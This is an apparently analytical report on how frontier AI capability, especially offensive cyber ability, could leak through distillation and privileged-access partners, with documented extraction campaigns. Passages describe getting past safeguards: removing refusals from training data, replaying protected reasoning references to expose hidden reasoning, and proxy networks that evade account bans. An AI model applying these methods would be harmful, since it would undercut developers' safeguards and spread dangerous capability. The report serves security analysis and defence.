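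The computing here is the inference budget, which is how much work the student may do on a task after training. Exact traces give an advantage only at the top of the budget range, possibly because they teach the student a lengthy method that it needs a large budget to finish. This advantage could still matter in practice, since someone hunting for a difficult flaw would probably pay for a large budget.

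OpenAI took the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit how much offensive ability leaks. That seems fair for large budgets. But both students learned from the teacher, so the difference between them measures only what the hidden reasoning adds. That difference could be small even if both students gained a lot from the teacher.

The results also matter for partners who see no more of the reasoning than other customers, because a student model trained on what those customers see did better at the lower budgets.

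### Why further training narrows the gap

An experiment led from the University of Oxford helps explain the result. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on mathematics problems by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Distillation alone did worse than reinforcement learning alone in almost every case, and the combination did best.

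The reason has to do with problems that a model solves only occasionally. If its chance of solving one on a single attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning favours successful attempts, so a student model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it. If the student has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If distillation raises its chance of success per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 56%. A test taken straight after distillation would show little improvement, because the student still fails 19 times in 20, but it now succeeds often enough to learn from further reinforcement learning.

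Distillation is good at this first step because of how it penalises errors. The penalty for a piece of the teacher's text is −log q, where q is the student's probability of writing it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 6.9 when q is 0.1% and 2.3 when q is 10%. Training therefore pushes hardest on methods that the teacher uses and the student almost never tries. The student becomes more likely to try them but often gets them wrong. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the student's probability on the attempts that work.

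The teacher's text therefore doesn't have to be complete or even quite accurate. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher whose full reasoning they could see. They had one model summarise that reasoning and a weaker one expand the summaries into approximate traces. A 3-billion-weight student from Meta's Llama family did worse after distillation on these reconstructions than on the originals, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder sets of test problems.

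They then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using the summaries that the companies' APIs return. For comparison, they obtained the full hidden traces through a weakness that they disclosed to the companies. The two kinds of data again gave similar results after reinforcement learning, but student models trained on reconstructions sometimes lost more of their ability in easier mathematics.

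All of this work was on mathematics, and the students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion weights. The researchers expect similar results for coding agents, which produce a lot of visible text between steps, but they didn't test any. OpenAI's study is a partial check, because it covered security tasks and also found that further training removed much of the advantage of exact traces. But its result at the largest budget suggests that summaries may not always be good enough.

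### What the student's maker has to supply

The same records can produce very different copies, depending on who has them. A rival AI company already has a strong pretrained model, a stock of practice tasks and the machines to run reinforcement learning. Someone who stole a partner's records would probably start from an open model and might be able to afford only the fine-tuning.

The starting model supplies general knowledge, command of programming languages, and the ability to follow a long argument. A few thousand answers about security could not teach these from scratch. Javaheri and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning is limited in practice by the methods the starting model is already likely to use. Distillation loosens that limit, but only for methods that appear in the collected text.

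The second constraint is computing power. Reinforcement learning needs more of it than any other stage after pretraining, because the student has to write many answers to every problem. The Oxford-led team used Isambard-AI, a British national computing facility, but still lacked the computing power to run this stage on students with more than 3 billion weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, ran three cycles of distillation and reinforcement learning to build its R1 model. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that in a real attack, the stolen text would supplement or replace the data a company uses to start such a cycle.

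Fine-tuning on another model's text can also make a student worse. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one experiment in which researchers mixed two kinds of training data half and half and labelled each kind as a separate mode in the student's instructions. The student did worse in one mode and normally in the other. The researchers concluded that it had learned shallow habits from the text it was imitating but kept its general ability. If so, the damage would be partly repairable, and an obvious method to try is further training that rewards correct answers.

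A copier therefore has reason to pick a student model that is already close to the teacher. The closer the student is, the less it has to learn from the teacher, but the less the copier gains by copying.

### How much output is enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a working definition of a successful distillation attack. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an attack meets the definition if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on agentic tests that Anthropic considers high-risk, which cover coding, offensive cyber work and biology.

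Because of the second condition, volume alone does not meet the definition. Ten thousand poems, for example, would meet the first condition but not the second. But the student does not have to come close to the teacher's capability, so an attack can count as successful and still produce a much weaker model.

Ten thousand transcripts is a small number for an organisation. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users, and with all 75 contributing, each would need about 133 sessions. If sessions averaged 20,000 output tokens, the set would total 200 million tokens, and the output would cost $8,000 at Mythos 5.2's list price. A busy security team could plausibly produce that much in its normal work. It is less certain that the records would make good training data, because ordinary work is repetitive and a copier would prefer varied problems with checkable answers.

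Anthropic's newer defences may make little difference to a patient copier. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Someone on course to collect a million transcripts would still get 10,000 after a 99% cut.

The report's definition of an attack also fits partners badly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes it as unauthorised, systematic extraction of transcripts to train a separate model that breaches Anthropic's usage policy and circumvents controls such as regional restrictions. A partner that secretly trained a model on its own records would breach the policy but might not have to circumvent any controls, because Anthropic had already given it access.

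### Harmful ability from harmless answers

Even if a developer blocks dangerous requests, a student model can learn much of what it needs for dangerous work from answers to harmless ones. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in chemistry in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about making harmless substances, screened out chemicals that might be useful for weapons, and generally used 5,000 of the remaining requests. These were not the kind of request that Claude's safeguards are meant to block. The researchers fine-tuned open models on the answers and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

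They measured the result as the share of a performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = [ m(F) − m(W) ] / [ m(S) − m(W) ]

Here m is the score, W is the open model before training, F is the same model after training, and S is the stronger model with its safeguards bypassed. If W scored 1, S scored 3 and F scored 1.78, F would have recovered 39% of the gap. The researchers found roughly that share for Llama 3.3 70B. The figure is a share of the difference in scores, not the percentage of the time that F's instructions would work.

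Scoring was difficult, for much the same reason that people overrated the copies of ChatGPT. An earlier method counted technical keywords and penalised only 10.5% of the mistakes the researchers planted in good answers. They replaced it with a model that compared each answer, part by part, with reference answers. The new method agreed with human experts 88% of the time, compared with 75% for keywords and 72% for choosing the longer answer, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes. The researchers also controlled for length, so a student couldn't score better just by writing more. Cyber ability is easier to measure in this respect, since a tester can run an exploit and see whether it works.

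The student gained more when it trained on more answers or learned from a more capable teacher. Answers about general science or engineering helped much less than answers about chemistry. Training on harmful answers worked better than training on harmless ones, which suggests that the safeguards limited the student's gains but did not prevent them.

This last comparison is the closest evidence on what a partner could gain from answers that the public cannot collect, such as working exploits. If cyber ability behaves like chemistry in the experiment, a student model trained on such answers would improve more at attacks than one trained on the same number of Fable's ordinary coding answers, though some coding skill would probably carry over to attacks too. However, the 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for cyber, because the experiment used a much older teacher model and writing a procedure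 is a different skill from carrying out an attack over many steps.

### Why refusals need not transfer

A student model learns to refuse from examples, as it learns everything else from the teacher model, so it will learn to refuse if the collected answers include refusals. If the copier deletes the refusals, or never sends requests that would produce them, the training will contain no examples of refusing. The copier has good reason to delete them, because they take up room in the data and add no skills.

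A partner's records of the model's answers may need little cleaning, because relaxed safeguards leave fewer refusals in them. A student model trained on these records learns both the skill and the tendency to answer restricted requests. The teacher model's safety may have depended on its developer checking who was asking, and the student has no such check.

The student may also still refuse some requests because of its earlier training. Its maker can remove these refusals, and many open models can already be downloaded in altered versions that almost never refuse. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from such versions. Their experiment shows that a student can gain dangerous skill from harmless answers, but not whether a student's existing refusals would survive the training. To test that, someone would have to take a student that still refuses, train it on the same answers, and count how often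 it refuses afterwards.

Anthropic expects that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. The way distillation works supports this. A careful developer could add its own safeguards, but they would be secure only as long as it kept the weights private.

The copy doesn't include the classifiers, which stay on the developer's servers, but they can still make the copier's training data worse. An older model answered the requests flagged on Fable 5, so a copier who didn't notice would have trained the student model on weaker answers to the very requests for which the copier most wanted Fable 5's answers.

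### GLM-5.3 and a Gemma coding model

In a passing remark that the writer labels as opinion, ai.rud.is calls GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), "equally capable" to Mythos 5. It gives no test results. It also points out that GLM-5.3 has none of the restrictions on access. If the comparison were right, Anthropic would be restricting an ability that anyone could already get elsewhere.

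The case that GLM-5.3 is a copy starts with Z.ai's use of Claude. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's September findings, reports that Z.ai made more than 3.4 million exchanges through 273 fake accounts in June and July. Z.ai first targeted Fable's cyber ability, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened its protections. Javaheri and colleagues also cite a report that Fable's cyber safeguards foiled such an attempt by a rival developer, which appears to be the same campaign.

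This is good evidence that Z.ai wanted Claude's abilities, but much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 gained them. GLM-5.3 was already available when ai.rud.is wrote in August, so Z.ai had only a few weeks to use the last of the data. The records may have gone into GLM-5.3, a later model, or both. If GLM-5.3 did gain abilities from Claude, most of them probably came from Opus 4.6, which is older and less capable than Mythos. unwire.hk notes that all seven Chinese developers in Anthropic's findings had targeted Anthropic's public models.

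Equal ability would not prove copying either. Z.ai does its own pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the practice tasks and judgments it got from Claude could have helped without passing on much of Claude's text. A strong GLM-5.3 could result from any mixture of these. To separate their effects, Z.ai would have to compare versions trained with and without the Claude data, and only Z.ai can do that.

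The other disputed example is a small coding model, based on Google's open Gemma models, that was reportedly trained on Fable 5's traces. This is technically plausible. Kaunismaa and colleagues included a 27-billion-weight Gemma among the student models they trained on Claude's answers, and Javaheri and colleagues got useful gains with much smaller models.

But "Fable 5 traces" could mean summaries of Fable's reasoning, reconstructions of the full reasoning, or records of its coding sessions without the hidden reasoning. Anthropic shows customers summaries of Fable's reasoning and also shortens much of the text Fable writes between tool calls. Training on any of these traces would make the Gemma model a derivative of Fable, but not its equal. A fair test would compare it with the same Gemma model before the training, to show whether the training helped, and with one trained equally long on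 another teacher's coding answers, to show whether using Fable made a difference.

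## By what routes could capability leave through a partner?

Capability could leave through a partner by at least eight routes, and the partner itself sets out to build a copy in only one of them. In the others, an employee, a thief, a customer, a data vendor or a government gets the model's answers through the partner, or someone takes the weights from a company that hosts them. No student model is publicly known to have been trained on a partner's records of Mythos or of OpenAI's cyber models. However, most of the routes have documented cases involving models on general sale, and contractors used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026.

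| Route | Evidence with a restricted model | Evidence with other models |
|---|---|---|
| The partner trains on its own records | None; inferred | Ordinary users have done it |
| An employee or contractor collects answers | Unauthorised use, but no known collection for training | None; inferred |
| A thief uses a partner's key or login | Contractors obtained a key that reached Mythos Preview | Documented |
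| Someone resells the access | None; inferred | Documented |
| The partner's product passes on answers | None; inferred | Documented |
| Someone sells or steals stored transcripts | None; inferred | Documented |
| A host loses the weights | None; inferred | An employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model in 2024 |
| A state compels a partner | None; inferred | None; inferred |

### The partner trains on its own records

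A partner already holds its requests and the model's answers, so its engineers could train a model on them in breach of the contract. They would have everything the partner's tier allows, including working exploits that the public cannot get, and could request more answers chosen for training, within their budget and any contractual limits. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all Glasswing partners, develop their own models, so they have the strong starting model and computing power that most thieves lack. There is no evidence that any of them has trained on Mythos's answers without permission.

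The developer could see the requests but not the training, which would happen on the partner's computers. Requests written specifically for training might stand out if, for instance, they were a long series of puzzles unrelated to the partner's software. If the partner trained only on records of its normal work, the developer would see nothing unusual in its logs. The evidence would be in the partner's training records, in what its staff knew, and perhaps in the finished model.

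The closest documented cases involve ordinary users. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a smaller OpenAI model to help translate and process them, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, and published the method. A university group could therefore work with a training set about as large as the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, but the size of the set does not show how much cyber ability a student model would gain.

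### An employee or contractor collects answers

Someone who works for a partner could copy the model's answers without their employer knowing. They could take whatever their own login produces, plus any records that colleagues keep in shared storage. Ten thousand transcripts totalling 200 million tokens are roughly 800 megabytes of plain text, which fits on a memory stick.

If the employee copied existing records, the developer would see only the original, legitimate sessions. The employer is more likely to notice the copying, provided it logs who opens and moves files. If the employee ran extra sessions to collect more answers, those would also appear in the developer's logs.

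Contractors who rate a model's answers have similar opportunities, and they far outnumber partner organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They had about 133 million exchanges with its models, an average of 2,660 each, with the biological classifiers off throughout. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and Anthropic concluded that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of those vendors before April 2026.

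At the average rate, four contractors together would have passed 10,000 exchanges in those eleven months. But most of the conversations were short, and there is no public count of how many involved a restricted model. Anthropic's review looked for biological misuse, not for people collecting training data, and found no clearly concerning case.

### A thief uses a partner's key or login

An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anyone who has the key can generally use the model as that customer until someone cancels the key, unless the developer also checks where requests come from. Someone who steals a partner's key can choose what requests to send and gets the partner's relaxed safeguards.

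This has happened with a restricted model. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. To collect 10,000 transcripts in that time, they would have needed about 714 a day, or one every two minutes around the clock. Software could do that easily if the key's limits allowed it. How much they took is not public. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that may concern the same incident. The users in that report said they used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity.

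A stolen key may leave clear traces, such as requests from an unfamiliar network or tasks unrelated to the partner's business. The developer can see both, and the partner may notice a larger bill, but these signs help only if someone checks for them. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks that used compromised customer accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time. This is harder for partners with zero data retention.

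An attacker may steal the partner's key from a supplier rather than from the partner's own systems. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who broke into business software suppliers and took their customers' AI keys. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks.

### Someone resells the access

A partner, or an employee acting alone, could let paying outsiders send requests through the partner's account. The buyers could choose requests whose answers would be useful for training a model, and the reseller could keep a copy of every answer. The volume would depend on the partner's usage limits and how much of that allowance the reseller chose to sell.

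Ordinary access is often resold. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies rely on networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic found one account that appeared to belong to a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

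The developer could see that mixture of unrelated work, and it should stand out more in a partner's account than in an ordinary one because the partner has described its purpose in advance. The developer would not see the payments, which would go to the reseller. Resellers also have to advertise, which is risky when only a few organisations could be the source. There would be some demand, though. IANS mentions a private Discord channel whose members hunt for access to unreleased models.

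### The partner's product passes answers to its customers

If a partner builds the model into a product, its customers can collect what the product shows them. A chat window or coding assistant may show the model's answers nearly in full, while a scanner might show only a patch. One customer might collect a few thousand answers, and a group of customers could pool theirs.

The partner knows which customer made each request, while the developer may see only a large flow of requests from one account. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, describe the same difficulty with aggregators, which are services that offer many companies' models through one connection. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user.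 The agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Those partners had ordinary Claude models, not Mythos. This route is mostly closed for Mythos as long as Anthropic accepts no products that let outside customers prompt the model.

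### Someone sells or steals stored transcripts

Partners keep records of their requests and the model's responses for audits, debugging and their own research, and their tools may keep further copies. A data vendor could sell these records, or an intruder could steal them. The buyer or thief cannot choose the requests, so some of the material will be repetitive or useless for training. But one theft could yield everything the partner has stored since it joined the programme.

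Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this is hard to stop because the users were legitimate. The developer sees ordinary requests, and the sale happens later between two other companies.

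Attackers have also stolen prompts from three firms that run AI models for customers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, an aggregator, then removed 125 model connections from its list of those it treats as keeping no data. Stolen prompts can contain many of the model's answers, because in a long session the customer's software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new request. The host's storage and network logs are the most likely places to find traces of such theft.

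### A host loses the weights

A cloud company that runs the model may hold its weights, and a staff member or intruder who copied them would have the whole model. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, over a thousand times the size of the 10,000 transcripts above. Moving a file that large out of a data centre is easier to notice, and Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth partly for this reason. The host would be the first to see such a transfer, and the developer would see it only if it monitored the host's network or the host told it.

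No public case involves a host losing a restricted frontier model's weights. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer yet meets that higher standard. Anthropic also expects the risk to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

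### A state compels a partner

A government could order a partner company, or an employee within its reach, to hand over records, lend a login or copy weights. What it obtained would depend on what the partner held, so the volume could match that of any other route. If it took stored records, the developer would see nothing unusual, and a secrecy order might stop the partner from reporting it. New requests made with a borrowed login would, however, appear in the developer's logs.

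There is no documented case of a government compelling a partner to give access. Anthropic evidently takes the possibility seriously, since it can refuse an applicant who could be compelled to do so. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic bars the use of Claude in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The American agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but knowing about a campaign is different from ordering a company to carry one out. The risk is also not specific to China, because by June 2026 Anthropic was extending Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, whose governments have their own powers to demand data.

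### What account limits can do

Anthropic's figures for the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 average about 670 exchanges per account. Its later figures vary much more:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 a day |
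| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 3 million | 273 | 1,100 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |

The exchange and account counts are rounded, and the Zhipu average assumes that all the traffic went through the 273 accounts. Alibaba's total for May to July was 151 million exchanges. Dividing that by the 3,500 accounts used at the peak gives about 43,000 each, which is too high because other accounts were active at other times. One of Alibaba's two main pools held nearly 5,000 accounts, so the average was probably no more than about 30,000.

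Ten thousand transcripts in 30 days is about 333 a day. A person would have to start one by hand every 86 seconds for eight hours a day. An automated scanner could easily produce that many while checking a large codebase, so one busy partner account could reach the total through normal work.

The comparison with the campaigns depends on how many exchanges a transcript contains. The table counts exchanges, each a request and its answer, but a transcript of an agent at work may contain dozens. If every exchange counted as a transcript, 15 accounts at the February average could collect 10,000. At 20 exchanges per transcript, it would take 300 accounts. At that length, a single partner account would need about 6,700 exchanges a day, which is heavy use but possible for a company running many agents.

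A low limit per account is therefore a weak defence on its own. With a limit of 100 transcripts a day, collecting the transcripts would take 100 days instead of 30, still well within the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected competitors to catch up. The limit would also interrupt the large scans that partners joined the programme to run. The low February average doesn't prove that limits worked, because Anthropic was also banning accounts and the copiers had their own reasons to spread requests across accounts. DeepSeek's coordinated traffic, for example, suggested that the company wanted more speed and reliability as well as less chance of detection.

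Limits should still work better on partners than on the public. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once, and its operators could respond to a lower limit by opening more, but a partner cannot easily add thousands of vetted users. A limit also caps how much a thief can extract with a stolen key before someone cancels it. However, limits don't protect weights or transcripts that a partner has already stored.

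The volumes in the table also don't show how much a copier needs. Alibaba collected about 15,000 times the number of exchanges in Anthropic's definition, perhaps because it wanted to improve a whole family of general models. Anthropic's research found substantial gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Someone who wanted only exploit writing might need fewer still, but no public experiment has measured this with a restricted cyber model.

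### Are partners the weaker point?

There is a good argument that partners are unlikely to copy the model themselves. They are few, and the developer knows who they are. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) puts the initial group at about 50, compared with the 24,000 fake accounts in the February campaigns. The operator of a fake account can replace it cheaply after a ban, but a security company caught breaking its contract could lose access to the model, face a lawsuit and lose its customers' trust.

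The cases developers have caught so far support this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported further distillation by seven Chinese companies, three of which it had already named in February. All of it targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic said it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Zhipu's employees moved from Fable to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Public models are also good enough for most copiers, since Fable performs about as well as Mythos on most tasks.

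However, the argument is about what a partner would choose to do as an organisation, such as secret training or resale approved by management. It applies less to an employee who sells a folder of transcripts or a criminal who steals a key, because neither would bear most of the partner's losses. These people may also find a partner easier to attack than the developer. Summer Fowler, one of the experts quoted by IANS, said that security is "only as strong as the least-governed partner in the chain".

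The number of partners matters here too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance per year of losing a useful set of transcripts, independently of the others. With n partners, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each partner independently had a 1% chance of losing something, the chance of at least one loss would be 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion. The true rate is unknown, and partners that share software suppliers do not have independent risks. But even a programme that chooses careful partners can become more likely to lose something as it grows. Since October, Anthropic has also admitted individuals and set no default limit on the number of users at its lowest tier.

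The developer also does not always know who it is dealing with. In February Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups. It later found that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. A front company could try to join a privileged access programme in the same way, although the checks are now stricter and there is no public case of one succeeding.

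The lack of observed attempts against Mythos is good evidence that nobody has run a campaign of Alibaba's size through partners, but much weaker evidence against a small loss. Anthropic needed a tip to discover the contractors' key, and it could not directly see someone copying a partner's stored records. Incentives may also change. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects better defences against extraction to make stealing weights more attractive, and the same reasoning applies to partners' records.

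A company that wants millions of general coding or reasoning answers is therefore more likely to collect them through anonymous accounts than through a partner. Partners are the greater risk for the smaller body of material that developers withhold from everyone else, and an insider or a thief is more likely to take that material than the partner company itself is.

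## What do the documented extraction campaigns show?

American developers have reported companies collecting their models' answers on a huge scale, mostly through fake or resold accounts. The models they have named as targets were on general sale, and no published case involves an authorised partner. The record is therefore better evidence of what copiers want and how developers catch them than of what a partner would do. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who have not published their server logs.

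### DeepSeek and OpenAI, 2024

Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main partners, detected the earliest suspected case. Sherry's *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work* summarises a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers noticed a group, thought to have links to DeepSeek, transferring large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had evidence of distillation apparently linked to DeepSeek.

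OpenAI said only that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models, which was more cautious than the headlines. It declined to describe the evidence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said he had seen "substantial evidence". Nobody has published the volume of data, the number of accounts or the kinds of request involved, so outsiders have almost nothing to check.

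### Google and Anthropic, February 2026

Google gave more detail but did not say who was responsible or how many accounts were used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on February 12, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini show its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The questions covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the operator wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign while it was running and, according to the company, protected the reasoning.

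Google attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) treats Google's report as a self-assessment in which the company appears as both victim and hero. The same caution applies to most of the sources here.

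Eleven days later Anthropic named three companies that had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also explained how it had identified each company. Much of the evidence was request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request rather than its text.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | What tied the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
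| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe rewording | Metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

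DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. MiniMax's campaign is the best documented because Anthropic found it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average across all three campaigns.

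### How the proxy networks work

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants it usually goes through a proxy reseller, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station". The reseller opens accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses API keys stolen from real customers. It forwards its customers' requests through whichever account is available, so Anthropic can see which account a request came from but not who sent it.

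A large network spreads requests across the developer's own API and several cloud platforms, so banning one account barely disrupts it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), operators remove identifying information from each request, and central systems then route it based on availability and remaining quota. Some companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which is cheaper than paying per token.

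Resellers can profit a second time by saving the conversations and selling them to AI companies. The service that MiniMax ran through a shell company seems to have existed for this purpose. It offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to collect training data.

Many organisations use the same networks, so the account used for a request is weak evidence of who sent it. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The operators of a dating-app fraud also reached Claude through Chinese proxies. A developer therefore has to identify the company from the traffic itself, which is presumably why Anthropic relied heavily on metadata.

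### Anthropic's second report, September 2026

On September 10, Anthropic published figures for five more campaigns, totalling about 190 million exchanges. It also described SenseTime's and MiniMax's use of resold conversations, but gave no volumes.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning on coding, agentic and long tasks |
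| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, and answers to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, and answers to customers using coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grades, practice tasks and tests |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed customer sessions, rebuilt coding environments and grades |

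DeepSeek's July traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in the February report. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

These totals are not counts of training examples. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to have Claude tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to build its own training systems and to research model design, and it is unclear how much of that work is included in the 151 million.

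Anthropic says the records from Alibaba's campaign, which targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it didn't estimate how much the Qwen models improved.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also collected training data without writing the questions themselves, by silently forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping exchanges. Most of the accounts Moonshot used for this appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Its customers saw Claude's answers and thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. DeepSeek picked out users of certain coding tools, and some of the requests it relayed exposed live login details for a Russian government database.

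Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo model, saved the sessions, and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Most of the replaying began near the end of a free trial of MiMo, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to attract useful conversations.

Moonshot and DeepSeek relied on replay to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a protected reference to that reasoning so that a conversation can continue. The two companies took references from one session and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in another. Anthropic also describes an unnamed company that tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

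In September Anthropic again expressed high confidence in its attributions but, unlike in February, it did not explain the grounds for each company. Some details suggest what evidence it had. For example, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so Anthropic may have been able to read the company's code, which would be much stronger evidence than a shared network address.

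### The only case involving Fable

Only one distillation case in Anthropic's September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. It was Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cyber ability, and it failed.

Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of known vulnerabilities into "capture the flag" challenges, in which a solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Zhipu wanted a stronger model to solve them and tried Fable first, but Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results so badly that Zhipu gave up on it.

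It then collected solutions from the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic did not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If GLM-5.3 gained cyber ability from this campaign, much of it probably came from the other company's model. The safeguards protected Fable but did not stop the campaign, which moved to other models.

Zhipu may also have gained some cyber ability from its other records. Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model develop dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the collected text contains little about those subjects. Anthropic published no figures for this effect, but the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues is consistent with it.

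### OpenAI and Moonshot, July 2026

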